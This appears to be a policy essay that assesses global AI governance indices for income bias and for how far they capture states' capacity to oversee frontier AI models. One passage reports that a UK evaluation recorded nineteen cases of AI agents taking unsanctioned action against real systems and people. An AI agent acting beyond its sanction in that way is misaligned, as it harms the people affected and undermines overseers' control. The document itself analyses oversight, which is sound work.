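GIRAI's researchers accept programmes, projects, institutions or activities as evidence of implementation if a government has designed, funded or ordered them. The press statement that the EU-Africa Chamber republished gives the implementation rate for the world (55 per cent) and the Global South (45 per cent) but not for the Global North, where its other figures imply a rate of about 65 per cent. The average scores of 55 for the North, 27 for the South and about 35 for the world imply that about 39 of the 135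 countries are in the North. Those countries have about 430 topics with frameworks between them (39 × 11.1), and the other 96 have about 450 (96 × 4.7). Because these totals are nearly equal, the world rate should lie about halfway between the North's and the South's.

Multiplying these rates by the number of topics shows how the gap between rich and poor countries changes with the type of evidence. The same method works for binding rules, which make up 58 per cent of framework cases in the North and 22 per cent in the South.

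| Average number of GIRAI topics per country | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any framework | 11.1 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| With a framework and evidence of implementation | about 7.2 | about 2.1 | 3.4 |
| With a binding framework | about 6.4 | about 1.0 | 6.2 |

The gap between rich and poor states is wider on measures of action or legal force than on counts of documents. An index that mostly counts frameworks would therefore understate the gap, which fits the view that rich states have more capacity better than the view that the scores exaggerate their lead. However, rich governments publish more about their programmes, which may explain part of the measured difference in implementation. The EU's AI Act also gives its members binding rules that few of them would have written alone, so the figures in the last row depend heavily on one law.

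Implementation also varies by type of policy. In the 39 African countries, researchers found evidence of implementation for 66 per cent of frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20 per cent on ethics and sustainability. Labour and skills policies include training courses, which a ministry can run by itself. Rules on fairness or human oversight require other people to change their behaviour, and the government has to be able to check whether they did.

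Governments can also act without a policy framework. According to the press statement, 71 countries have a framework on AI literacy and 106 have some activity, so at least 35 governments are working on it without one. An index that scored only published policy would miss them, but GIRAI gives credit for programmes even where no framework exists.

About 58 per cent of countries have a framework on AI transparency, but only 18 per cent require public disclosure of the algorithmic systems the state uses. A country can therefore score high on transparency policy while its officials use systems the public doesn't know about.

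Even the implementation figures don't measure enforcement. A workshop for civil servants and an inspection of a hospital's diagnostic software could each count as a government initiative, and neither proves that a company or ministry obeyed a rule.

### Misuse by the governments that score well

Misuse of AI by governments themselves is the part of GIRAI closest to an observed outcome. Adeleke and colleagues define seven categories of unacceptable use:

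- biometric surveillance
- misuse in criminal justice and law enforcement
- social scoring
- AI-driven cyberattacks
- disinformation or influence operations
- AI weapons or AI in armed conflict
- discriminatory public services

Researchers record at most one case per category, and they found at least one credible case in 35 of the 135 countries.

The African countries named in the press statement are Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Kenya and Ghana have the third and fourth highest scores on the continent, both above the world average. Publishing good AI policy evidently didn't stop either government from using AI in ways that GIRAI's definition rules out.

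More documented abuse of AI among high scorers would not show that they abuse it more, because abuse is easier to document in open countries. Suppose governments misuse AI in 60 per cent of closed countries and 30 per cent of open ones, but researchers can document one case in five in closed countries and four in five in open ones. Researchers would then document misuse in 12 per cent of closed countries and 24 per cent of open ones, even though it is twice as common in the closed ones.

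These cases also cannot test GIRAI's total score, because that score already includes a penalty for misuse. A fair test would compare misuse with scores on the AI policy pillar alone and would need an estimate of how many cases go undocumented.

### What happens when governments aim at the score

A ranking can also change the behaviour it measures. Saudi Arabia's 2020 national data and AI strategy set a target of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030. Whether the country succeeds will depend heavily on which index is used, since GIRAI ranks it 67th.

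Levy Yeyati warns that countries "invest for the index" and points to glossy strategies, patent counts and showcase institutions, but his examples don't prove that motive. One is Singapore's Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, but Singapore created it in 2017, the year Oxford Insights published its first ranking, and had plenty of other reasons to do so.

Under GIRAI's scoring rules, publishing a guideline on one trust and safety topic adds about 0.95 points to a country's total score out of 100, and government programmes can add up to 0.8 more. Providing for an implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring adds at most 0.14. A government that wanted only to raise its ranking would therefore publish guidelines on more topics before funding a regulator for any of them.

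Pressure over rankings can distort the data behind them, as happened with the World Bank's Doing Business report. It ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments competed openly to rise in it. In September 2021 the Bank ended the series after the law firm WilmerHale reported that staff had altered data under pressure from their superiors. Changes to the 2018 edition had kept China in 78th place instead of 85th. WilmerHale traced the pressure to the office of Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, and to Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive, who denied wrongdoing. In the 2020 edition, altered data helped Saudi Arabia displace Jordan as the most improved economy.

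In this case, the manipulation happened inside the publisher, which is owned by the governments it was ranking. AI indices also have ties to governments they rank, though weaker ones. GIRAI's funders include Canadian and British government bodies, and it ranks both countries. AGILE's compilers are in Beijing, and it ranks China first. Neither fact is evidence of interference, and GIRAI's archived sources and audit trail would make tampering harder to hide.

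### Can a ranking cause real reform?

Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons argue in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that rankings influence governments, though they do not always defend the rankings' accuracy. They found that governments changed their regulations in response to Doing Business and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do so. India ran a campaign across several ministries and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. It also began ranking its own states. A ranking can give a minister who wants reform a deadline and an argument to use against reluctant colleagues.

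It is less certain how much of this reached ordinary businesses. Doing Business measured India through conditions in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms elsewhere did not count. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the time the law required for steps such as getting a construction permit, as recorded by Doing Business, with the time firms reported, and found that the first was a poor guide to the second. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett argue that where enforcement is weak, companies make deals with officials instead of following rules, so changing the rules may have very little effect.

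Bollyky and colleagues offer a related defence of health indices, saying that the GHS Index and the JEE were meant to identify gaps, not to forecast deaths in any one pandemic. More than 100 countries have undertaken a JEE and over 60 have written national action plans, which may help against other diseases. This defence is partly fair, but a list of gaps is useful only if closing them improves results, and the weak link between emergency plans and mortality gives some reason to doubt that it does.

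One way to distinguish reform from gaming is to look for improvement in things the ranking doesn't reward. If India's courts and permit offices also became faster in cities that Doing Business never measured, the reform was probably real. GIRAI's figures allow only a first step towards such a check for AI. Since the first edition, there have been 306 cases of a country newly covering a topic, 203 of them in the Global South. The index may have encouraged some of that growth, but so may UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, foreign aid programmes and the spread of chatbots. Points for new frameworks also don't measure whether regulators in those countries now receive more complaints, open more investigations or get answers from companies that used to ignore them.

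## What does overseeing frontier AI take, and do the indices record it?

A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are then used in products all over the world. A government can send an inspector to a hospital that uses a faulty diagnostic tool, but to find out whether a new model could help somebody write a computer virus, it has to get the answer from a developer that may have no office in the country, preferably before the model goes on sale.

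Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the laws, guidance and strategies of nineteen countries and the EU up to July 2026 for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, leaving out military and national-security rules. They call these jurisdictions AI middle powers, and by their definition none hosts a frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found are in binding law. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

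### What the job involves

| Function | What the state needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | A legal duty on developers to answer questions | Jurisdiction |
| Seeing models before release | Legal power, or the developer's consent | Jurisdiction |
| Testing models | People who can find out what a model is able to do | Money |
| Computing power | Hardware, or the budget to rent it | Money |
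| Learning of incidents | A duty to report, with a deadline and a penalty | Legislation |
| Sanctions | A company or a market within the state's reach | Jurisdiction |
| Independence | Funding and a right to publish that developers and ministers can't take away | Politics |

Testing can be expensive because a model may fail a task nine times and succeed on the tenth. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

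Suppose a model completes a certain hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts, and each attempt costs $500 in computing. Ten attempts cost $5,000 and have a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of revealing the ability. A hundred attempts cost $50,000 and have a 99 per cent chance. Testing ten models a year on 40 tasks would cost $2 million with ten attempts per task and $20 million with a hundred. These prices are invented, but the American testing centre's entire 2026 budget, $11 million, falls between the two totals.

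Money doesn't determine whether testers get access to a model. In Britain, access depends on the developers' agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published in November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham had asked AI companies to be transparent and was offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The government had to ask because it has no power to compel them. Open models are an exception, since anyone can download and test them. The American centre has published evaluations of several from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

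A duty to report incidents is easy to write. Schwab and colleagues break it into who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens to a company that fails to report. Ten of their twenty jurisdictions impose no such duty of their own. Only three provisions in the collection state both a deadline and a consequence. Each duty covers only what one company controls, so nobody would receive a report of harm that becomes visible only across several models.

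A state with testers can discover incidents itself instead of reading about them afterwards. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 account in which the British institute, across ten evaluation runs, recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

Independence is harder to assess. An evaluator that needs developers' goodwill for access has a reason not to upset them, and most people with the right skills have worked for those developers. The British institute's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These backgrounds aren't evidence of favouritism, and the expertise would be hard to find elsewhere.

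Funding can also create ties between governments and AI companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the institute, that will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will detect biological threats rather than judge its donors' models, so the conflict of interest is milder than it would be at the institute.

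Developers may also limit what evaluators can publish. Byrne (2026), a Labour MP, said at a parliamentary hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript he gives in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Prime Minister's proposals at the hearing included having independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.

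### Five governments, five arrangements

| Body | Money and staff | Access to models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | Before release, by agreement | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $11.0 million in 2026, $28.0 million requested for 2027 | By partnership with developers | None of its own |
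| EU AI Office | Under-resourced for its mandate, in Schwab and colleagues' view | By law | Can demand information, run evaluations, and order fixes or withdrawal |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Not established | Publishes methods that others apply | None |
| Kenya | Not established | No arrangement established | None yet; a bill is before parliament |

The AI Security Institute also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and it gives over £15 million in research grants. DSIT, the science and technology ministry that houses it, reports in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October 2026 the Treasury announced a further £120 million for the institute, without saying over how many years. Hürriyet Daily News, in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026), puts that at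 $161 million. At that rate, the institute's yearly £66 million is about $89 million.

CAISI, its nearest American equivalent, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The figures in the table come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, although the American economy is more than seven times as large as Britain's. That means Britain spends more than fifty times as much relative to GDP.

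Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. Britain already spends about that much. The 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget by $17 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a bipartisan bill that was a discussion draft in June, has a section on CAISI.

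But CAISI is only part of the United States' capacity to oversee AI. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Later that month, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, and asked officials to let its research appear where possible. The NSA surely has more money and more skilled hackers than CAISI, so American testing may have become both stronger and less visible. Most AI indices rely on public documents, so they would record only the loss of visibility.

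The EU AI Office has legal powers that Britain's institute lacks. It can demand information from a model's provider, evaluate the model, and order the provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Schwab and colleagues found eleven jurisdictions with a body mandated to evaluate AI, and the Office is the only one that can act on what it finds.

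The Office's weakness is its limited resources. Schwab and colleagues warn that providers, rather than the Office, may end up leading implementation of the code of practice meant to guide them.

In 2024 Singapore made an existing university centre its AI safety institute. Like India, it publishes testing methods and leaves others to apply them. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI testing bodies. It promised in its national strategy to set up a channel for reporting incidents but has not yet done so. Its AI bill, still in committee in July 2026, contains some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in Schwab and colleagues' sample. Passing the bill would improve Kenya's score in any index that counts laws, but wouldn't give Kenya a way to make an American company comply.

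### What three indices count

Three indices come closest to measuring these functions. The first is the AGILE Index. The second, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) by Zeng, Lu and colleagues from the same Beijing team, applies AGILE's framework to safety in 40 countries. The third is a composite score that Schwab and colleagues calculated for nineteen of their middle powers, excluding the EU.

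| Function | AGILE 2025 | *Global Index for AI Safety* | Middle-power composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | AI laws, by stage | Safety laws, mostly on cybersecurity | AI laws, by stage |
| Access before release | No | No | No |
| Staff able to test | Whether a governing body exists | Whether a safety institute exists | Status of the AI body |
| Computing power for testers | The nation's data centres and supercomputers | No | The nation's cloud, chip and AI industries |
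| Incident reporting | Number of known incidents | Number of known incidents | No |
| Sanctions | No | No | No |
| Independence | No | No | No |

When the indices cover an oversight function, they often measure something related to it instead. A national supercomputer doesn't help a tester who can't get time on it, so the British institute's priority access matters more than the machine's size. Both Beijing indices deduct points for recorded incidents, so a government that made developers disclose every serious failure could lose points if the press picked up the reports.

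### The United States in the AGILE Index

The United States led the first AGILE Index in 2024 and came second to China in 2025. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a looser American policy on AI legislation. Their example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Zeng and colleagues then scored the United States as a country still drafting comprehensive legislation.

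If the repeal cut the American mark for legislation from that of a law in force to that of a draft, it lowered the American total in AGILE by 1.8 points. China led by only 0.2 points, so the repeal alone could have decided which country came first.

There is a good case for lowering the United States' score, because Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and its repeal removed a real power to obtain information. But AGILE's rule is crude, since it would have deducted as many points for repealing an order that only stated aspirations.

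The rule also misses powers that come from other laws. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement and calls for voluntary access to models up to 30 days before release. However, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October 2026, describes the withdrawal and argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

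No country in Schwab and colleagues' sample could have done that to Anthropic worldwide. Yet a count of AI laws would show no change in the United States between May and July 2026, since export controls are much older than frontier AI. AGILE's 2025 edition came out eleven months before the withdrawal, so it could not have included it. A later edition that followed AGILE's published rules would have no way to record it.

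The episode is not proof of good oversight. A state can stop a model without knowing much about it, and when officials use that power without published criteria, developers have little idea what to fix. Of the governments discussed here, the United States has the strongest sanction and one of the smallest public testing budgets, so an average of the two would misrepresent both.

The country rankings also leave out state laws. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Several of the most important developers have their headquarters in California, which may be a more relevant regulator for them than most of the ranked countries.

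### Counting safety institutes

The *Global Index for AI Safety* has six pillars: the governance environment, national institutions, governance instruments, research, international participation, and planning for existential risks. The United States leads with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7), South Korea (70.3) and Japan (66.6).

As of February 2025, Zeng and colleagues counted nine countries with a national AI safety institution, along with the EU. The nine include all of the top eight countries in the ranking. The method records that these institutions exist and when they began, but not their budget, staff, access or powers. Canada's institute was three months old at the time of the count.

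The ninth country is Argentina, in 13th place. Its entry is the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the security ministry created to use AI against crime, not to check whether AI models are safe. Argentina has no entry in the list of safety laws and frameworks and took part in none of the ten international initiatives that the index tracks. Italy took part in four and ranks one place lower. Argentina's position therefore probably owes a good deal to a police unit whose name sounds like that of an AI safety body.

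The list of laws has a similar problem, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that most of them concern cybersecurity and information security. The American entry is a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats, the Saudi entry is a law against cybercrime, and the South African entry is a 2017 cybercrime bill. Germany's entry is its IT security act, and France and the Netherlands have no law listed. The EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office its authority over frontier developers, had already been in force for six months.

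Scores on the existential risk pillar depend on where AI companies are based. Government planning makes up 60 per cent of the pillar, and every government scored zero on it. The other 40 per cent comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave six AI companies for their safety strategies. The highest was Anthropic's D+. Countries without a graded company therefore score zero on the whole pillar, while the United States, Britain and China gain points from hosting developers with poor grades.

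Britain's points come from Google DeepMind, which is based in London and belongs to the American company Alphabet. But Schwab and colleagues include Britain among the countries that host no frontier developer. Ownership matters because a British order to DeepMind could conflict with an American order to Alphabet.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that developed countries are generally better prepared. Sorting their 40 scores by the World Bank's 2024 income groups, which AGILE also uses, shows how far this conclusion holds.

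| | High-income countries (28) | Middle-income countries (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.1 | 27.9 |
| Median score | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Countries with a safety institution | 7 | 2 |

The averages differ by 9 points and the medians by just over 1. Eleven rich countries score above 40 and raise their group's average. The other seventeen score between 17 and 28, the same range as every middle-income country except China and Peru. Denmark (19.1) and Belgium (17.1) score below Indonesia (23.9) and Colombia (19.6).

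### A composite for middle powers

Schwab and colleagues built their composite to check that their sample covered a wide range of countries. It is the plain average of six scores out of 10, for economic weight, defence, resources and computing, diplomacy, "democracy and AI governance infrastructure", and participation in international AI governance. France comes first with 8.15 and Kenya last with 3.42.

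The governance score averages up to seven parts. One is the status of the country's AI body:

- 10 for a founding AI safety institute
- 8 for an established body
- 5 for an announced one
- 2 for a proposed one
- 0 for none

Another is the stage of its general AI legislation. A law in full enforcement earns 10, partial enforcement 8, adoption 6, a pending bill 4, and a stated intention 2. EU members receive the higher of their national score and the EU's.

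The composite's other components include the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, the Oxford Insights ranking, the CAIDP index, and Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. The IMF and Oxford indices both rise with national income, and they agree so closely that the composite nearly counts the same thing twice.

Suppose two countries differ only in their results on the IMF and Oxford Insights indices. The rich one scores 0.75 on the IMF index and ranks 10th of 195 on the Oxford index, while the poor one scores 0.45 and ranks 100th. After rescaling, the rich country leads by 3.0 points on the IMF part and 4.6 on the Oxford part. This combined lead of 7.6 points is about three quarters of the 10 points that a founding safety institute would earn, though neither index records whether a country can test a frontier model.

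Income also enters directly, because a country's economic score includes its rank on GDP per capita. When all the parts are counted, the AI body and the AI legislation each make up 2.4 per cent of the total (1/7 × 1/6). Military spending makes up 8.3 per cent.

Schwab and colleagues write that the composite predicts very little about the governance produced by the twenty jurisdictions in their sample. South Africa scores 6.5 for governance infrastructure and Brazil 4.8, yet South Africa is the only one with no provision on any of the four subjects they searched the law for: systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Brazil has three binding instruments in force, and it and the EU together account for more than half of the binding provisions in the sample. France and Germany score at or near the top of the composite but have no binding instrument of their own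 that imposes duties concerning general-purpose AI.

Their reading of individual provisions is much better evidence, but it is still evidence about law. They name capacity as a subject for later research because they recorded which bodies exist and their mandates, but not whether those bodies have the staff, money or technical skill to carry them out.

### Does wealth buy oversight?

There are reasons to think that the capacity to oversee frontier AI depends on national income. Testers and computing power cost money, and seven of the nine countries with a safety institution in early 2025 were rich. Of the other two, China has frontier developers of its own and Argentina had its police unit. Kenya could not easily pay for 100 technical staff who could earn far more at a developer.

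But 21 of the high-income countries in the Beijing sample, or three quarters, had no such institution. Twelve of the 21 are EU members and can rely on the AI Office. The other nine, among them Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand, could each afford an institution many times the size of CAISI. Income also doesn't explain why Britain spends more than the United States, since Americans are richer. Wealth makes testing affordable, but whether a state does any seems to depend on political choice.

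A regulator's power to sanction a developer probably depends more on the size of its market than on the wealth of the people in it. Suppose a developer earns $1 of profit a year for every $10,000 of a country's GDP, and obeying a regulator's demands costs $50 million a year. The developer would earn $400 million in India, which has a GDP of about $4 trillion, and would comply. It would earn $45 million in Denmark, which has a GDP of about $450 billion, and might leave. India would therefore have more power over the developer, even though Danish income per head is more than twenty times India's. An index that follows GDP per capita would rank the two countries in the wrong order.

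Even the EU's market may give it less influence abroad than it seems. Schwab and colleagues report that analysts disagree. Some argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation only for Europe, at little extra cost, so European rules need not change the model itself. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, and that making a separate version for each market would cost so much that European standards will become the global minimum for companies that sign the code. The answer would determine whether a small country can benefit from European enforcement without any of its own.

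Test results are easier to use across borders than sanctions are. If someone shows that a model can find flaws in banking software, the finding holds in Nairobi as well as London, so a poor state that can see the results doesn't need its own laboratory. Burnham has said that Britain will open its institute's expertise to other countries. Classified American benchmarks, by contrast, limit what other countries can learn. Schwab and colleagues also suggest that a state could keep a database of serious incidents and share it with the EU AI Office, which can act on them. They caution, however, that the better-funded partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda.

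Borrowed capacity of this kind would hardly appear in an index based on whether a country has a national institute. A shortage of capacity everywhere would hardly appear either, because min-max rescaling gives the best country in the sample full marks however little capacity it has. Britain's institute wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026 that it believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them.

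## What would a measure free of income bias need?

No existing index shows whether a government could find out what a new frontier model can do. Anyone building an index that does so without also rewarding wealth would need to define "free of income bias" clearly, because critics use the phrase for two properties that conflict.

Some critics want a score that has no correlation with income. Others want a score that treats two equally capable states alike whatever their incomes, a property called measurement invariance:

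expected score, given capacity and income = expected score, given capacity alone

In the model behind the residual method, if capacity (C) and income (Y) have a correlation of 0.6, a score uncorrelated with income would be C − 0.6Y. Suppose two states both have a capacity of 1, but one has average income and the other is a standard deviation richer. The first scores 1 and the second 0.4, so the richer state loses 0.6 points only because it is richer. A score that is invariant to income at a given capacity gives both states 1, and across all countries it rises with income because capacity does.

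Educational testers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of methods for finding biased test questions, separates "impact", a real difference between groups in the ability being tested, from differential item functioning, in which people of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly because of their group. Only differential item functioning is a fault in the test. By this standard, a correlation of zero between an index and income may even be a sign of bias.

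An index of whether states can oversee a frontier developer should aim for invariance. A model that helps criminals write malware is as dangerous in Zambia as in Norway, and raising Zambia's score because it is poorer wouldn't help its officials test the model.

An income-adjusted score suits a development bank that wants to compare effort among peers, because raw scores would probably lead it to fund its richest applicants every year. Comparing countries within a narrow income band is often enough, because wealth then raises all their scores by about the same amount. Since GDP figures are public, publishers of an invariant score can leave the income adjustment to users.

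### Start with a task

Index compilers would do better to start with a definition, though they usually start with the data they can get. For example, the capacity to oversee frontier AI could be defined as a state's ability to find out what a new model can do and to act on the answer, either by its own means or through an agreement it can rely on.

A reference task makes the definition concrete. Within 30 days of a model's release, the state should obtain the model, test it for an agreed set of dangerous abilities, get written answers from the developer, and decide whether to restrict it. The 30-day limit is a judgement, and more states would fail a shorter one. Unlike min-max rescaling, a fixed task also gives the scale an absolute meaning, so if no government can complete the task, none should score near the top.

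The items should record what officials did, and each needs a guard against cheap imitation.

| Item | What to record | Cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Powers used | Share of formal demands that developers answered in full | Ask only for what developers already publish |
| Tests completed | Share of the year's new frontier models tested within 30 days | Make a few quick attempts on each model |
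| Qualified staff | People who pass a common practical exam, per regulated developer | Give IT staff new job titles, if there is no exam |
| Time to act on an incident | Days from the first public report to an order, a warning or a formal inquiry | Issue a statement that commits nobody to anything |
| Follow-up | Share of serious findings that led to a fix, a restriction or published reasons for neither | Label few findings serious |

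Most of these measures are rates, because governments differ in how many chances they have to act. Staff per developer, though, mostly reflects the number of staff, because the same ten or so developers sell almost everywhere. That is reasonable, since testing a model takes as many people in Denmark as in India. Dividing by population would reward small countries for teams too small to do the work.

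Incidents are hard to compare when each country has its own. But a widely used model can fail in many countries at once, which gives their governments the same problem on the same day. For example, the British institute reported incidents in July 2026, and Schwab and colleagues note that two frontier developers did too. Any government could have asked for details, and an index could record which governments asked and how many days they took.

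### States with no frontier developer

The typical government has to regulate models built abroad "by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. They discuss the writer Anton Leicht's argument that such states can't realistically constrain frontier developers and should instead govern how people and companies use AI. If he is right, the reference task tests most countries on a job they should leave to others.

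That objection is reasonable as policy advice, but it doesn't change what a state can do. France and Germany host no frontier developer either, by the definition Schwab and colleagues use, so a low score here doesn't penalise poverty. The measure should set every state the same task, using the model as companies sell it in that state. Pre-release access, which host states can get far more easily, should appear in a separate column.

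A state that relies on a partner's test results should get credit if it has signed an agreement with that partner and its officials have received and used at least one result. Otherwise the index would reward a poor country for opening its own small laboratory even when using a partner's results would protect its citizens better.

Marking items "not applicable" and averaging the rest would be a mistake. A state that passes both of its two applicable items would score 100, while one that passes six of eight would score 75, despite passing three times as many.

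An index should also score a blank as 0 only when it is a "confirmed absence". Schwab and colleagues use that label only after a researcher has searched the jurisdiction's official sources and an outside expert has reviewed the results without identifying anything further. They mark other gaps "coverage uncertain" until someone resolves them. Without this distinction, they point out, a government that considered a duty and rejected it looks the same as one that nobody examined.

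### Testing each item for bias

Once each item is a yes-or-no question, compilers can test whether income changes the odds of a yes among equally capable states:

logit P(item) = α + βC + γY

P is the probability of a yes, and logit P is the log of the odds, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)). α sets how easy the item is, β is how strongly it depends on capacity, and γ is how strongly it depends on income at a given capacity. For an unbiased item, γ is 0.

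Take the item "has published an AI strategy" and 136 invented countries, with capacity and income each simplified to two levels, 0 and 1.

| | Poorer states with a strategy | Richer states with a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | 24 of 60 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| High capacity | 10 of 20 (50%) | 28 of 36 (78%) |

Among low-capacity states, the odds of having a strategy are 24 ÷ 36 = 0.67 for the poorer ones and 14 ÷ 6 = 2.33 for the richer ones, 3.5 times as high. Among high-capacity states, the odds are 1 for the poorer ones and 3.5 for the richer ones, the same ratio, so γ = ln 3.5 = 1.25. Moving from low to high capacity multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so β = ln 1.5 = 0.41. On the log-odds scale, this item depends on income about three times as strongly as on capacity.

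Overall, 75 per cent of the richer states have a strategy, compared with 43 per cent of the poorer ones. Some of that gap could reflect capacity rather than bias, because more of the richer states are capable. If the richer states published strategies at the same rate as equally capable poorer ones, 46 per cent of them would have one. So capacity explains about 4 percentage points of the gap, and bias explains the other 29. If an index awards 10 points for having a strategy, a capable poorer state scores 5 on average and an incapable richer one scores 7.

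Real data might instead give a negative γ, which would mean the item favours poor states. Donors sometimes pay for strategies in poor countries, while a rich government with a competent regulator may not bother to write one.

An item can also be biased by measuring capacity better in one group than in another. Holding regular meetings with developers might be a good sign of capacity in a country where few officials can arrange them, but not in one where everyone holds them. Adding a term δ × C × Y to the equation would detect this, since δ is 0 when the item is equally informative at every income.

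An item can fail the test and still belong in the index. Wallin and Huang warn that a group difference can appear because the measure of ability leaves out part of what the test is supposed to cover. Suppose compilers based C on legal powers alone. An item on computing time for testers would then have a positive γ, because money buys a real ability that C omits. Deleting the item would make the index worse, so the compilers should broaden C instead.

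### Why some items have to be trusted in advance

The example assumed that somebody already knew each state's capacity. Nobody does, so compilers have to estimate C from the same items they want to test. The model then has a gap that more data can't close, because for any number k,

βC + γY = β(C + kY) + (γ − βk)Y

If compilers add k × income (Y) to every state's capacity and reduce each item's income effect (γ) by βk, where β is the item's weight on capacity, the model predicts the same answers. Compilers therefore can't tell from the answers alone whether rich states are more capable or the items are easier for rich states.

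Compilers can solve this with an anchor, an item they have good reason to believe is unbiased. Setting its γ to 0 leaves only one possible value of k. But a biased anchor distorts all the other estimates, as Wallin and Huang show with a numerical example of five items and two groups. In the version below, the groups are rich and poor states, and the figures show how much easier each item is for a rich state than for an equally capable poor one.

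| Item | True advantage for rich states | Apparent advantage if item 5 is the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

With item 5 ("has published an AI strategy") as the anchor, the three fair items look biased against rich states, and the estimated capacity of rich states rises by 0.8. The model fits the data as well as before, so a team that trusted item 5 could conclude that the three fair items were biased and delete them.

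Some statistical methods avoid choosing an anchor by assuming that most items are fair. One picks the k that minimizes the total size of the biases, which in this example means treating the median bias as zero. The median of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0, so the method gets the right answer. But if the true biases were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the median would be 0.6, and the method would overstate the capacity of rich states by 0.6 and find the two fair items biased. Wallin and Huang list widespread bias as an unsolved problem for methods without anchors. The assumption looks unsafe for AI indices because so many of their items are easier for rich countries.

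The best anchor would probably be a common exercise in which the organisers send every participating government the same model with a hidden flaw and record which ones find it within 30 days. Laboratories that test blood or drinking water already check themselves this way, with identical samples. A rich state could hire contractors for the exercise, but it could also hire them to test a real model, so the result would still reflect capacity. Items about legal powers would need a separate anchor.

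### Invented regulators

Some parts of capacity, such as whether a regulator acts independently, need expert judgement, with its risks of uneven strictness and a wealth halo.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* to address differences in how strictly people rate. They argue that relying on questions experts believe to be unbiased leaves open how the experts know. Instead, they have respondents rate themselves and then several invented people, who serve as the anchor, on the same scale. Every respondent reads the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings of the invented people show how respondents use the scale.

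The best-known result concerns how much say people feel they have in government. King and colleagues surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party. The respondents also rated vignettes of five invented people who lacked clean drinking water. The last can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. About 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. Correcting for how respondents rated the vignettes reversed the order of the two countries.

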